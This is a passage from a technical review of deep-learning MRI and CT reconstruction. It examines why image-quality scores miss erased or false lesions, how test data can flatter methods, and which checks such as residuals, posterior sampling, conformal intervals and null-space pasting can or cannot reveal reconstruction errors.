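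More recent results still don't separate the two parts. The heart model CardioMM's squared error was almost four times as large at the European centre absent from its training data as at the centres included in it, but that comparison alone can't show how much of the increase comes from the outdated prior.

Average image quality is a poor guide to how well a method reconstructs abnormalities that are rare in the training data, and direct evidence is scarce. Darestani and colleagues measured the error around real abnormalities in 22 knee images. The variational network did best and the sparsity method worst, the same order as for whole images. But 22 images are too few to show much about how well a method reconstructs a lesion that appears once in several thousand scans, and a lower squared error doesn't guarantee that a radiologist would see the lesion.

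### Training for robustness and adapting to a new scan

Some details that networks miss can be recovered from the measurements. Morshuis and colleagues point to work by Cheng's group, who inserted small features that networks failed to reconstruct and provided evidence that in many cases the measurements did contain them. Better training could help, for example by searching for features or perturbations that make the network fail and adding them to its training. Heckel and colleagues also describe improving robustness by placing mathematical limits on the learned part of a network. These limits can reduce accuracy, consistent with the accuracy-stability theorem in the previous section.

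Training on more varied data addresses distribution shift more directly. The tests described earlier, including SDUM's in 2025 and those of Arguello and colleagues in 2026, suggest that training on mixed scans does little harm and helps some networks far more than others.

Training on a mix of populations increases the error for some patients when the measurements don't show which population each patient belongs to. A network trained on equal numbers of patients from the two clinics above treats the lesion as 27.5% likely and returns about (4.18, 5.83). Its error falls from 8.145 to 5.41 at the specialist clinic but roughly doubles at the original clinic, from 0.855 to 1.77. The body part and contrast are usually obvious from a real scan, which probably explains why mixing them in training does so little harm. A scan is less likely to show how common a faint lesion is among a hospital's patients,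 so that information would have to come from another source.

Engineers can also adapt a network after it reaches the hospital. In test-time adaptation, they can run the self-supervised training described earlier on only the measured lines of the new scan. ConvDecoder goes further and fits all its parameters to a single scan, which may be why it handled the move from knees to brains better. Darestani and colleagues suggest that even a classical method could tune its settings on one undersampled scan.

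Adaptation can correct a mismatch that shows up in the measured lines, such as a different contrast or noise level. It can't correct the specialist clinic's problem, because (5, 5), (2, 8) and (4.85, 5.15) all match the reading of 5 exactly and leave the network no error to learn from. Adaptation also gives each patient a slightly different network, so a hospital would have to validate the adaptation procedure as well as the starting network.

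## What image-quality scores measure and miss

Most of the comparisons so far rely on PSNR or SSIM, which measure how close a reconstruction is to a reference image. Engineers use these scores to train networks, tune settings and decide competitions. But hospitals want to know whether a lesion will still be visible, and a high score is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

### Four common scores

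The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the reference, averaged over all pixels. PSNR puts it on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

Here peak is the largest value a pixel can take. With pixel values from 0 to 1, 35 dB means an MSE of 0.000316, or a typical error of about 0.018 per pixel. Doubling the assumed peak adds 6 dB without changing the image, so PSNR figures from papers that don't state their peak are hard to compare.

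SSIM compares small windows of the two images. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness in the reference window and the reconstructed one, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance, the score for that window is

(2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern. The image's SSIM is the average over all windows. The constants c and d, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero, but they also reduce the penalty for losing faint detail. Suppose a lesion with a contrast of 0.02 fills half of an otherwise flat window, which gives a variance of 0.0001. If the reconstruction erases the lesion, the ratio of the second factors is still 0.0009/0.0010, or 0.9.

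A learned perceptual score such as LPIPS compares two images using the internal maps of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, instead of comparing their pixels. The computer runs both images through the network and, at several layers, scales the list of filter responses at each position to unit length. It subtracts one image's list from the other's, weights the differences, squares them and averages over positions, then adds up the layers. The weights come from people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original. A lower score is better. LPIPS penalises blur more than PSNR does, but it measures similarity using features learned from photographs, not from diagnosis. Jin and colleagues reported it only as context, because none of the standard scores directly tests whether the visible details are true.

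### Erasing a small lesion

Erasing a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels with a contrast of 0.2 from a 320 × 320 pixel image that scores 35 dB lowers the PSNR by 0.13 dB, provided the existing error is unrelated to the lesion. The lesion covers 25 of 102,400 pixels, or 0.024%, and erasing it adds 25 × 0.2² = 1 to the total squared error. The MSE therefore rises by 1/102,400, from 0.000316 to 0.000326.

Erasing the lesion lowers the score by half the margin by which SDUM beat the runner-up on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Brightening the whole image by 0.003, which nobody would notice, lowers it by the same amount. So does adding the lesion to a healthy patient's image, since squaring discards the sign of the error. If only one test image in a hundred contains such a lesion, a method that erases every lesion loses about 0.001 dB on average.

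SSIM is no more sensitive to the lesion. With windows of 7 × 7 pixels, only 121 of the image's 98,596 windows include any part of it. Even if the score in all 121 fell from 1 to 0, the image's SSIM would fall by only 0.0012.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for a whole brain volume in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*. Under their error model, erasing a 100 mm³ lacunar infarct (a small stroke deep in the brain) changes PSNR by about 0.03 dB.

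Scoring only the area around the lesion makes its erasure much easier to detect. In a 9 × 9 box around the 5 × 5 lesion, the same erasure lowers the score by 16 dB. But someone has to know where to put the box. The fastMRI+ project makes this possible for some findings by adding expert labels of abnormalities to the fastMRI knee and brain scans. Mai and colleagues found no named dataset that covers acute stroke or bleeding.

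### Asking an observer to find the lesion

Task-based assessment measures how well an observer can perform a specific task using the images. For lesion detection, researchers insert known lesions into half of the test objects, simulate measurements of every object and reconstruct the images. The observer then scores each image by how strongly it suggests a lesion.

A threshold turns these numbers into decisions. Lowering it catches more real lesions but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a lesion gets a higher number than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers can also estimate the AUC by showing a person pairs of images, one with a lesion and one without,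 and measuring how often the person picks the one with the lesion.

Human readers are expensive, so many studies use a mathematical observer. A very simple one subtracts the average brightness in a ring around the suspected lesion from the average inside it. A Hotelling observer uses a weighted sum of pixels, with weights that take account of the expected lesion and the way noise varies across the image. The channelized version first reduces the image to a handful of filter outputs. Its usual figure of merit is d′, the gap between its average numbers with and without the lesion, in standard deviations. For white noise of standard deviation σ and a lesion with pixel values s, at a known position on a known background,

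d′ = ||s||/σ

For the 5 × 5 lesion, ||s|| is 1. If all the error in the 35 dB image is white noise, σ is 0.018 and d′ is 56, so the observer would almost never miss the lesion. After the erasure, d′ is zero and the observer can only guess.

The ideal observer makes the best possible use of the data. It computes how probable the measurements are with a lesion and without one, and takes the ratio. Li, Kc and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* that no reconstruction can exceed this observer's AUC on the raw measurements. In the two-pixel example, that limit is 0.5 among patients with a reading of 5. It is the same for every method, although their average squared errors range from 0.855 to 17.1.

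Reconstruction can still help people, who are not ideal observers and see a lesion more easily when there is less noise around it.

### When image scores and detection disagree

*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large simulated trial run at the US Food and Drug Administration. A diffusion model generated synthetic brain slices, and the researchers inserted either a blurred short line or a blurred pair of dots into the white matter. The observer had to tell which it was, a standard test of resolution. The simulated scanner had eight coils and collected either a full scan or one accelerated 4.9 or 16.4 times. The conventional method transformed each coil's zero-filled data and combined the results into an image. The AI method used a U-Net to clean up that image.

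The mathematical observer was itself a neural network, trained on cases that a human reader had always got right. To check it, four trained readers who were not physicians each judged 160 pairs of images for every combination of method and acceleration, with signals 5 to 8 mm long:

| Scan and method | PSNR | SSIM | Correct, readers | Correct, network observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9×, conventional | 28.39 dB | 0.678 | 91% | 95% |
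| 4.9×, U-Net | 33.94 dB | 0.818 | 95% | 98% |
| 16.4×, conventional | 26.64 dB | 0.594 | 89% | 95% |
| 16.4×, U-Net | 33.54 dB | 0.808 | 96% | 96% |

(The signals were brighter in the 16.4× scans, so only the two methods at the same acceleration are comparable.)

At 4.9 times, the network observer's AUC was about 25% lower on U-Net images than on full scans for 4 mm signals and 5% lower for 5 mm signals. At 16.4 times, the losses were about 40% and 10%. AUC cannot exceed 1, so a 40% loss leaves at most 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet the U-Net's PSNR was only 0.4 dB lower at 16.4 times than at 4.9 times. In one example, the U-Net turned a line into what looked like two dots, but its image still had a better PSNR and SSIM than the conventional one.

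Yu and colleagues conclude that image scores and task performance lead to different judgments of the U-Net at 16.4 times acceleration, because the network observer did about as well or slightly better with the conventional images for most signal lengths. But their human readers were right more often with the U-Net at both accelerations, and at 16.4 times their accuracy on the shorter signals rose from 83% to 93%. No reader in this check saw 4 mm signals or full scans, which is where the largest losses come from. The study is good evidence that PSNR can miss a loss of resolution, but rather poor evidence that the U-Net didn't help people.

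Li and colleagues found a wider gap in a simulation that placed a small blurred lesion at random in the white matter of similar synthetic brains. At fourfold acceleration, a U-Net raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.97, but a network observer did not detect the lesion any better, and in their example images the lesion disappeared. Even at twelvefold acceleration, the U-Net scored 0.95, compared with 0.70 for a full scan reconstructed conventionally, so choosing by SSIM would favor the twelvefold scan.

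*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) compared a plug-and-play denoiser with total variation and filtered back-projection, each tuned for the best PSNR. On small images of digits, the denoiser beat total variation by about 3.4 dB at moderate noise but did worse at showing inserted lesions. On real slices from 40 patients, with three doses and three numbers of projections, the order was reversed. The denoiser's PSNR was between 0.93 dB below total variation's and 0.33 dB above it, while its AUC was higher in all nine conditions, by 0.03 to 0.16. Total variation's AUC was also lower than that of filtered back-projection with a smoothing filter in all nine. A likely reason is that a heavier penalty removes noise from the whole image, which raises PSNR, but also flattens a few small spots, which barely lowers it.

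This is a single-author study of one small denoiser. Its analysis was not fixed in advance, and it used the simple disc-and-ring observer instead of human readers. But other studies have found the same kind of gap. In low-dose CT, *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) reports that denoising improved PSNR and SSIM overall but lowered detectability in all 27 runs for lesions with a contrast of 160 Hounsfield units, the highest it tested, although lesions that bright may still be easy to see afterwards. In *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks* (2022), people looking for a faint disc in U-Net images did well enough to justify twofold undersampling, whereas threefold looked acceptable by SSIM and squared error. The gap also occurs without neural networks. *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022) cites earlier results in which a hand-designed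 penalty greatly improved SSIM but barely changed a Hotelling observer's AUC.

Detection tests can also miss errors. An observer that checks only the known position of a lesion won't detect a false one elsewhere. Abo Oraig counted false lesions separately on the digit images and found 0.43 lesion-like blobs per image when the denoiser's training data didn't match the test, compared with 0.03 for total variation. The result also depends on the lesion researchers insert, and a blurred disc is only a rough approximation of a tumour.

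Few groups run such tests. Of the 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 were recorded as having both an image score and a reader assessment on the same data, and none as using a mathematical observer. These are minimum counts because they come mostly from titles and abstracts.

### Test data that make the problem easier

Every score also depends on where the test data came from. Raw k-space is scarce, so researchers sometimes download finished MRI images, apply a Fourier transform to get artificial k-space, and delete part of it to simulate a fast scan. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can make a method look better than it is.

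Many scanners enlarge an image by adding zeros around the edge of k-space before transforming it. The artificial k-space is then larger than the original, and the real data occupy only its centre. Since the usual sampling patterns favour the centre, they keep more of the real data than the stated acceleration implies. When padding doubled the grid, a pattern that kept 17% of all positions (nominally sixfold acceleration) kept up to 38% of the real ones, an actual acceleration of only 2.6-fold.

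Shimron and colleagues tested compressed sensing, dictionary learning on image patches, and the unrolled network MoDL, retuning or retraining each for every version of the same knee scans. Twofold padding reduced their errors by 26 to 42%. JPEG compression had a similar effect because it removes fine detail that a method would otherwise have to recover. At fourfold acceleration, heavy compression cut MoDL's error by 36% even though the images looked worse. The reference had lost the same detail, so the score did not reflect the loss.

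The advantage disappears on a real scanner. When networks trained on padded data were given unpadded data, their performance fell by up to 47%, and fine detail around the meniscus blurred. Some researchers argue that processed data are good enough for ranking methods against each other. Shimron and colleagues accept that this is sometimes true, but point out that people compare acceleration factors across papers, so a team that tests on raw data can look uncompetitive. They ask dataset owners to document every processing step, and users to check k-space for empty borders and crop them.

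An older problem, the "inverse crime", arises when researchers simulate the measurements with the same A that the method later inverts. In Abo Oraig's digit test with 20 noiseless projections, total variation beat the denoiser by 12.9 dB under these conditions. When the simulation used a finer pixel grid than the reconstruction, its lead shrank to 5.1 dB.

The reference image may be a reconstruction too. The public CT collection that Abo Oraig used has reconstructed slices as its ground truth, so a blob counted as "false" there is unsupported by the reference but may still be present in the patient. In MRI, *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025) studies datasets in which a parallel-imaging algorithm has already filled in part of the supposedly complete k-space. If a reference is missing a lesion, methods that also lose it score better.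 In the two-pixel example, if the reference were (5,5) for a patient with the lesion, the flat image would get a perfect score and the correct one would be penalised.

### What readers' ratings show

In many studies, radiologists rate images from 1 to 5 for sharpness, noise, artefacts or confidence in the diagnosis. These ratings are good evidence of whether radiologists would be willing to work with the images. They also reflect ghosts and streaks that may barely change a score averaged over pixels.

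Sharpness and noise, however, are properties of the image alone, so a reader can judge them without knowing anything about the patient. A network trained to remove noise will tend to do well on both. Confidence ratings measure how sure the reader feels, which can differ from how accurate the reader is. If a method returns the flat image for a hundred patients with a reading of 5, a radiologist could report "no lesion" with a confidence rating of 5 every time. The report would be wrong for five patients, but their ratings would be the same as those for the other 95. A noisier image that left the radiologist unsure would get a lower rating, even if the doubt was justified.

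Averaging ratings hides rare failures, as averaging over pixels does. If one rating in a hundred drops from 5 to 1, the mean falls by 0.04.

Readers often disagree as well. Mai and colleagues report agreement of 0.457 and 0.386 among radiologists in the 2020 fastMRI competition, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is identical rankings. Even readers who agree can be wrong, because they would all miss a lesion that doesn't show in a flat image. The review also rated 22 of 57 reader studies at high risk of bias in how they tested the reconstruction, in some cases because readers could see the reference while scoring, which a radiologist reading a fast scan in a clinic won't have. A study needs a diagnosis established independently of the image to measure how often readers are right.

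### What the scores are still good for

PSNR and SSIM take seconds to compute, and a very low score nearly always means something is wrong, such as a mismatched k-space grid or a programming error. They are also reasonable for comparing two versions of the same method on the same raw data with the same settings, especially when the difference is several decibels. They work best for linear methods, for which Yu and colleagues note that better scores often go with better detection. Networks also need a training loss that can be evaluated millions of times, which is feasible for a computer but not for a panel of readers.

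Small differences in score are less reliable. A team choosing among a few settings that score within half a decibel of each other could insert lesions of the size it cares about and pick the setting that shows them best.

All four scores need a reference image, which a hospital does not have after a fast scan. The test by Buğday and colleagues suggests that another reconstruction is a poor substitute.

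## Checking one image when the truth is unknown

Several checks can work without a reference image of the patient. They can reveal that an image is inconsistent with the scan data, or that a different image would fit the data equally well. Deciding which of two images that fit the data is right requires another measurement.

### The residual

The residual check needs the raw measurements, the reconstruction, the forward model and an estimate of the noise. It detects image content that is inconsistent with the measurements. If a network returns (4,7) for a reading of 5, the predicted reading is 5.5, and the error is obvious if the noise is well below 0.5. But the flat image (5,5), the lesion (2,8) and the mean (4.85, 5.15) all pass the check, since all three have a residual of zero.

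The residual can also be a normal size when the image is missing a detail that the scanner did record. If a scan has 34,356 independent readings, as in Genzel and colleagues' knee test, and each has noise of standard deviation σ, the squared residual of a perfect image is about 34,356σ², with a standard deviation of 262σ². If the network erases a lesion that contributes a signal of total size 10σ to the measurements, the squared residual rises by only about 100σ², well within its normal variation. Comparing the residual with the exact pattern that this lesion would leave makes the lesion stand out by ten standard deviations, but someone has to choose the lesion and its position first.

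A very small residual isn't reassuring, because an image that matches every noisy reading exactly also reproduces the noise. A large residual can come from an error in the forward model, for example because the patient moved, even when the network has added no false detail.

Withholding a few measured lines from the network makes the check more informative. The software reconstructs the image without them and compares the predicted lines with the measured ones, much as self-supervised training does. The withheld lines are in the null space of the reduced scan, so the comparison tests some of what the network filled in. It can't test lines the scanner never measured, and it tests an image made from less data than the final one.

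### Spread across several draws or networks

Software usually summarises a posterior sampler's draws as a map of each pixel's standard deviation. A high standard deviation is a sign that the measurements do not determine that pixel's value well.

In the two-pixel example, an ideal sampler gives each pixel a standard deviation of 3 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.65. This standard deviation is the same for every patient with a reading of 5, whether or not they have the lesion.

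The map doesn't show what is uncertain. A value of 0.65 could mean a little grain in every draw or a full lesion in 5% of draws, and a radiologist would treat these very differently. Looking at the draws helps if there are enough of them. In the lesion case, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 draws will show the lesion, and it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the training images held no lesions, every draw is (5,5), even for a patient who has the lesion. The spread is then zero and gives no warning of the error. Iagaru and colleagues also warn that a sampler that strays from the true range of images can make a hallucination look like a high-confidence feature. In their satellite test, described below, they note that 11 draws from a diffusion model may vary in their details and still all differ from the true image.

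Some groups train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs disagree, which is different from the posterior's standard deviation. With unlimited training data from the two-pixel population, every network trained on squared error would return (4.85, 5.15), and the disagreement would be zero. If each network instead trained on its own random sample of 100 patients, the share of lesions would vary by chance, and the outputs for the first pixel would have a standard deviation of about 0.065, a tenth of the posterior's. With 10,000 patients each, it would be 0.0065. More training data makes the networks agree more closely, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that the reading leaves about the patient. Disagreement is better at exposing unfamiliar anatomy, where too few training examples constrain the output, though networks with the same gap in their training data can make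 the same mistake.

### Hallucination indices

A hallucination index condenses a set of draws into a number. Iagaru and colleagues mention indices that compare the posterior with the prior, and one that compares it with a reference distribution using the Hellinger distance. For two lists of probabilities p and q, that distance is

H = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

The index is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the reference is the exact two-pixel posterior, a sampler trained only on lesion-free images scores √(1 − √0.95) = 0.16. The ideal sampler scores 0, yet a single draw from it is wrong for 95 patients in 1,000. The index measures the sampler as a whole, so developers can use it to compare samplers in a simulation, where a suitable reference distribution is available. A radiologist can't use it to determine whether the lesion on the screen is real.

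Comparing the posterior with the prior is closer to a check on one scan, since it can reveal where the measurements had little influence. In the two-pixel population, the probability of a lesion is 5% in both the prior and the posterior, which correctly shows that the reading gave no information about whether there was a lesion. However, the comparison depends on the prior, and if the prior contained no lesions, it would again give no sign of one.

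### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a method's errors on earlier cases to put an interval around its answer for a new one. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the finished method on n calibration cases that it was not trained on and whose true values are known.
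2. Give each case a score that rises with the error, such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the truth.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will accept.
4. For a new case, the interval contains every value whose score would be no higher than that one.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The interval therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the truth. This holds for any network, because a poor one gets wide intervals.

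But the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose the calibration cases are 99 patients from the two-pixel population and the network returns 4.85 for the first pixel. Its error is 0.15 for each healthy patient and 2.85 for each patient with a lesion. About five of the patients have lesions, so the 90th smallest error is 0.15 and the interval runs from 4.70 to 5.00. It contains the true value for every healthy patient and for none of those with a lesion, yet its coverage is 95%, above the required 90%. The interval would be wide enough to include the lesions only if the calibration set contained ten or more of them, which has a chance of about 3%.

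Asking for 99% coverage nearly always gives an interval from 2.00 to 7.70, which does contain the lesion's value. Every patient with a reading of 5 gets this same wide interval, so it can't help the radiologist choose whom to examine further.

Averaging coverage over pixels hides the problem even more. The 5 × 5 pixel lesion in the previous section makes up 0.024% of its image, so intervals that miss the true value at every lesion pixel lower the image's coverage by only 0.024 percentage points.

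Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025), in *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*, measured a similar effect on abdominal organs. They used a variant called conformal risk control, which limits the average share of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that fall outside their intervals. The program widens the intervals until

(n/(n + 1)) × (average share missed in calibration) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

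With 512 calibration scans and a tolerance ε of 10%, the average share missed in calibration can be at most 9.8%. On two public CT collections with simulated noise or low-dose measurements, every version of the method kept the overall share missed below 10%. The versions without a separate limit for each organ did so by covering the background more often than necessary and the organs less often than the 10% tolerance requires. Setting a limit for each organ fixed this but made the intervals 25 to 39% wider on average.

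A guarantee for the liver can still fail on a small tumour inside it. A separate limit for tumours would require the software to identify the tumour voxels in a new patient, which it can't do if the reconstruction has erased the tumour.

The same weakness appears outside reconstruction. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that a standard conformal method met its overall target on *OrganAMNIST*, a collection of small CT images for testing organ recognition, but fell short within subgroups. The method offered more than one possible organ for only 10 of 17,778 test images.

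The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the calibration patients. At the specialist clinic, where half the patients with a reading of 5 have the lesion, the interval from 4.70 to 5.00 would cover the truth only 50% of the time, and nobody could detect the drop from the measurements.

### An interval for every pixel of an MRI scan

Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, tested calibrated intervals on fastMRI scans at accelerations of 2 to 10. They froze an end-to-end variational network and trained two U-Nets to estimate from its output how far each pixel's true value might lie above or below the reconstructed one. Calibration then multiplied these distances by a common factor. For brain scans the factor rose from 1.31 at twofold acceleration to 1.87 at tenfold, so the uncalibrated intervals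 were much too narrow.

The width of the interval followed the true error quite closely when the researchers blurred the maps of both before comparing them. On brains at fourfold acceleration, the average correlation between the two was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a simpler network that predicted the size of the error directly. On knees the figures were 0.80 and 0.24. Without blurring, the interval's correlation on brains fell to 0.39, which they attribute to pixel-level noise in the error map. The U-Nets' outputs also scale with the brightness of the reconstruction, so some of the agreement may only reflect larger errors in brighter tissue.

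A correlation of 0.91 is still useful for deciding which region of a scan needs more data. Giannakopoulos and colleagues used the highest uncertainty at fourfold acceleration as a threshold. In one healthy brain, the uncertainty stayed below this threshold even at tenfold acceleration. In two patients with abnormalities, the uncertainty near the lesions or in noisy regions exceeded it at sixfold. A scanner could use such an uncertainty map to determine when to collect more lines, but the conformal procedure doesn't provide a rule for doing so.

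They also inserted an artificial bright lesion at sixfold acceleration, and the uncertainty rose sharply around it, which shows that the map can respond to unfamiliar content that is visible. An erased lesion is harder to detect, because the two U-Nets take only the reconstruction as input, not the measurements. If the network produces the same image for a healthy patient and a patient with a lesion, the intervals will be the same too. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that confidently wrong reconstructions make the uncertainty unreliable.

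### Guarantees for a clinical quantity

A cardiologist needs to know how well the heart pumps, which an interval for each pixel doesn't show. *CUTE-MRI* (Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrated two clinical measurements, the left ventricle's ejection fraction and the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap.

Their software draws 20 reconstructions from the current measurements. A segmentation network outlines the anatomy in each, and the software calculates the clinical value w from the outlines. The mean ŵ is the estimate, and the standard deviation s shows how much the reconstructions disagree. In the calibration cases, the score is |w − ŵ|/s, the error in units of the predicted spread. If q is the cut-off score, the interval for a new patient is

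ŵ − qs to ŵ + qs

For example, if the 20 reconstructions give an average ejection fraction of 52% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and q is 3, the interval runs from 46% to 58%. The scanner keeps collecting data until the interval is narrow enough. Fischer and colleagues set the maximum width at 15 percentage points for ejection fraction and 0.5 cm³ for cartilage. They simulated this with complete scans, starting at 32-fold acceleration and gradually revealing more lines. They report shorter scans than with fixed protocols. But an interval 15 points wide would leave many treatment decisions open.

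Stopping early selects scans with narrow intervals, so 90% coverage at every acceleration doesn't by itself ensure 90% coverage among the scans that stop at a particular acceleration. Wen and colleagues propose a multi-round scanning procedure whose guarantee applies to the last round.

Wen and colleagues also deal with reports that contain several findings. If five intervals each contain the true value 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time. Each would need about 98% coverage for all five to be right 90% of the time. Errors in real findings are rarely independent, so they calibrate the findings together and try not to make the intervals for any one finding needlessly wide compared with the others.

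Earlier work used the output of a disease classifier as the target. The interval then covers what the classifier would have returned for the true image. This is useful for measuring the damage done by the fast scan, but it does not establish whether the patient has the disease. Another target is image quality. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) puts a calibrated bound on PSNR or SSIM without the reference image, by comparing the reconstruction with posterior draws. Such a bound can be used to reject a bad scan, but an image with a high PSNR can still be missing a lesion.

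A more direct option is to control missed disease. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) explains that conformal risk control can limit the expected false-negative rate when software outlines a structure, so a tumour counts in full however little of the image it covers. The calibration set must then contain outlined tumours, and *QUTCC* (2025) points out that such labels aren't always available in imaging problems. The guarantee would also require flagging a large share of patients in the two-pixel example. Since all patients there have the same reading, missing fewer than 10% of lesions would mean flagging more than 90% of everyone.

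### Searching for another image that fits

In May 2026, Iagaru and colleagues published two procedures for finding other images that fit the patient's measurements. One is an automatic search that doesn't use the network. It uses the forward model to simulate the measurements of every image in a collection of realistic images, and keeps the images whose simulated measurements match the patient's within a given noise level. It then returns the two kept images that differ most. Any method must have an error of at least half the distance between these two images on one of them, and a person can look at the pair to see whether the difference matters. For a reading of 5, the search would return the flat image and the lesion if the collection included both kinds of two-pixel object.

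The search failed on MRI. Iagaru and colleagues made single-coil images from more than 16,500 slices of fastMRI brain scans and simulated eightfold acceleration with 22 central lines. They didn't know the right noise level, so they found the closest pairs of measurements and checked whether a U-Net still reconstructed them differently. Each reconstruction contained details found only in its own original, so the differences between the measurements were too large to count as noise. Heads vary in so many ways that thousands of slices probably don't include two near-matches. A failed search doesn't show whether the scan is safe, since the missing match may exist in a patient outside the collection.

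The search worked better on images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. The task was fourfold super-resolution, from pixels 10 metres wide to 2.5 metres. There were only 179 pairs of coarse and fine images, so Iagaru and colleagues cut them into patches 40 metres across, which gave more than 160,000 examples. Small patches resemble one another much more often than whole scenes do, and the search found many cases where two patches matched in the coarse image but differed in the fine one.

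Cutting up the image also discards its context. In one case the search returned a patch of farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but physically possible. The results show which local details the satellite can't distinguish, but an analyst still has to judge how plausible each one is.

### Pasting a detail into the reconstruction

The other procedure answers a specific question, such as whether the network could have missed a cyst at this position. It works only when the forward model is known and linear. A user first confirms that the reconstruction z looks realistic and fits the data, then takes a cyst from another patient's image and moves it to the chosen place. Let d be the change that this would make to z. The program keeps only the null-space part of d, using the same split as *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, and adds it to the reconstruction:

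z + (d − A⁺Ad)

It also smooths the edges of the pasted region, which can slightly change the predicted measurements. Apart from that, the new image fits the scan as well as z does.

If the result looks realistic and still shows the pasted-in cyst, the measurements can't rule out a cyst there. If the cyst has vanished or turned into something unrealistic, the scanner would have recorded a real cyst there, so the user can trust a data-consistent reconstruction that shows none. The same procedure can test a suspicious feature by pasting healthy tissue over it.

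In the two-pixel example, pasting the lesion (−3,3) into the flat image gives (2,8), which is a realistic image, so the reading doesn't rule out the lesion. Pasting in a change that brightens both pixels by 3 has no effect, because that change has no null-space part. If the change were real, the sensor would have read 8.

On the eightfold MRI data, Iagaru and colleagues added blood vessels to one brain, removed some from another and replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, in a third. They also added a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the middle of the brain, which experts had labelled in another scan. All the altered images looked realistic. When the researchers simulated scans of these images, the U-Net's output closely resembled its output for the corresponding unaltered brain, and the cyst didn't appear. If a real patient had had this cyst, the network would have erased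 it, and the residual could not have revealed the error.

A mass from another patient, by contrast, left a clear trace in the measurements, probably because a large structure contributes more to the coarse ripples, which the scanner records in the centre of k-space. The mass's null-space part also looked very different from the original mass. A consistent method therefore couldn't have invented or erased the mass in its original form. It was unclear whether the altered image was realistic, so a partial loss remained possible.

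The cyst is the most worrying result, but the test used a single simulated coil, and the extra coils of a clinical scanner might well have recorded the cyst. The examples show that the procedure can separate vulnerable details from safer ones, but not how often fast scans lose cysts.

On the satellite images, changing the condition of some buildings barely changed the coarse measurements, so no method could tell from the coarse image alone whether the buildings were in good repair. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, the null-space part of the change only blurred them, because the coarse image showed that something was there. An analyst could therefore trust a consistent reconstruction about the presence of houses but not about the state of their roofs.

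Both procedures show what is possible but don't estimate how likely it is. Pasting also requires someone to think of the right detail, and a radiologist is unlikely to test for a disease that nobody suspects.

### A second measurement

The easiest comparison is with a conventional reconstruction from the same data. If the conventional image shows a lesion that the network's image lacks, the radiologist has reason to suspect that the network removed something the scanner recorded. But both images come from measurements with the same null space. For a reading of 5, the conventional image might be (5,5). This would match the output of a network that always returns the flat image, and so appear to confirm the network's mistake in every patient with the lesion.

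Repeating the scan with the same sampling pattern gives new noise, so it can expose an error that depended on the noise in the first scan. It can't reveal anything in the null space. In the two-pixel example, the sensor would read 5 again. Changing which lines the scanner skips is more informative. In the example, measuring the first pixel alone would give either 5 or 2, which would show which image is correct.

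A second MRI sequence measures another property of the tissue, and a real lesion often appears on both sequences. Iagaru and colleagues reproduce images from a clinical study in which a commercial network created false signals in the images of two patients' temporal lobes. The signals could have been mistaken for disease, but other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesion there.

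Suppose that a second sequence shows 90% of real lesions and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients, and that its errors are independent of the first scan's. For a patient with a reading of 5, a positive result raises the probability of a lesion from 5% to 49%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.6%. Agreement between the sequences would be much weaker evidence if the same network processed both and learned the same false pattern, because the errors would no longer be independent. Some lesions appear on only one sequence, so a radiologist can't dismiss every finding that is missing from the other.

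The extra scan uses up some of the time that acceleration saved, so it is most practical when a quicker check or the patient's symptoms have already raised a doubt. The table assumes that each check is done correctly.

| Check | Image contradicts the measurements | False or erased detail in the null space | Disease absent from the training images | New scanner or population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
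| Residual | Yes, if the misfit is large enough | No | Only if it causes a misfit | Only if it causes a misfit |
| Spread of posterior draws | Not reliably | Warns, if the prior includes the detail | No, if the prior excludes it | Unreliable |
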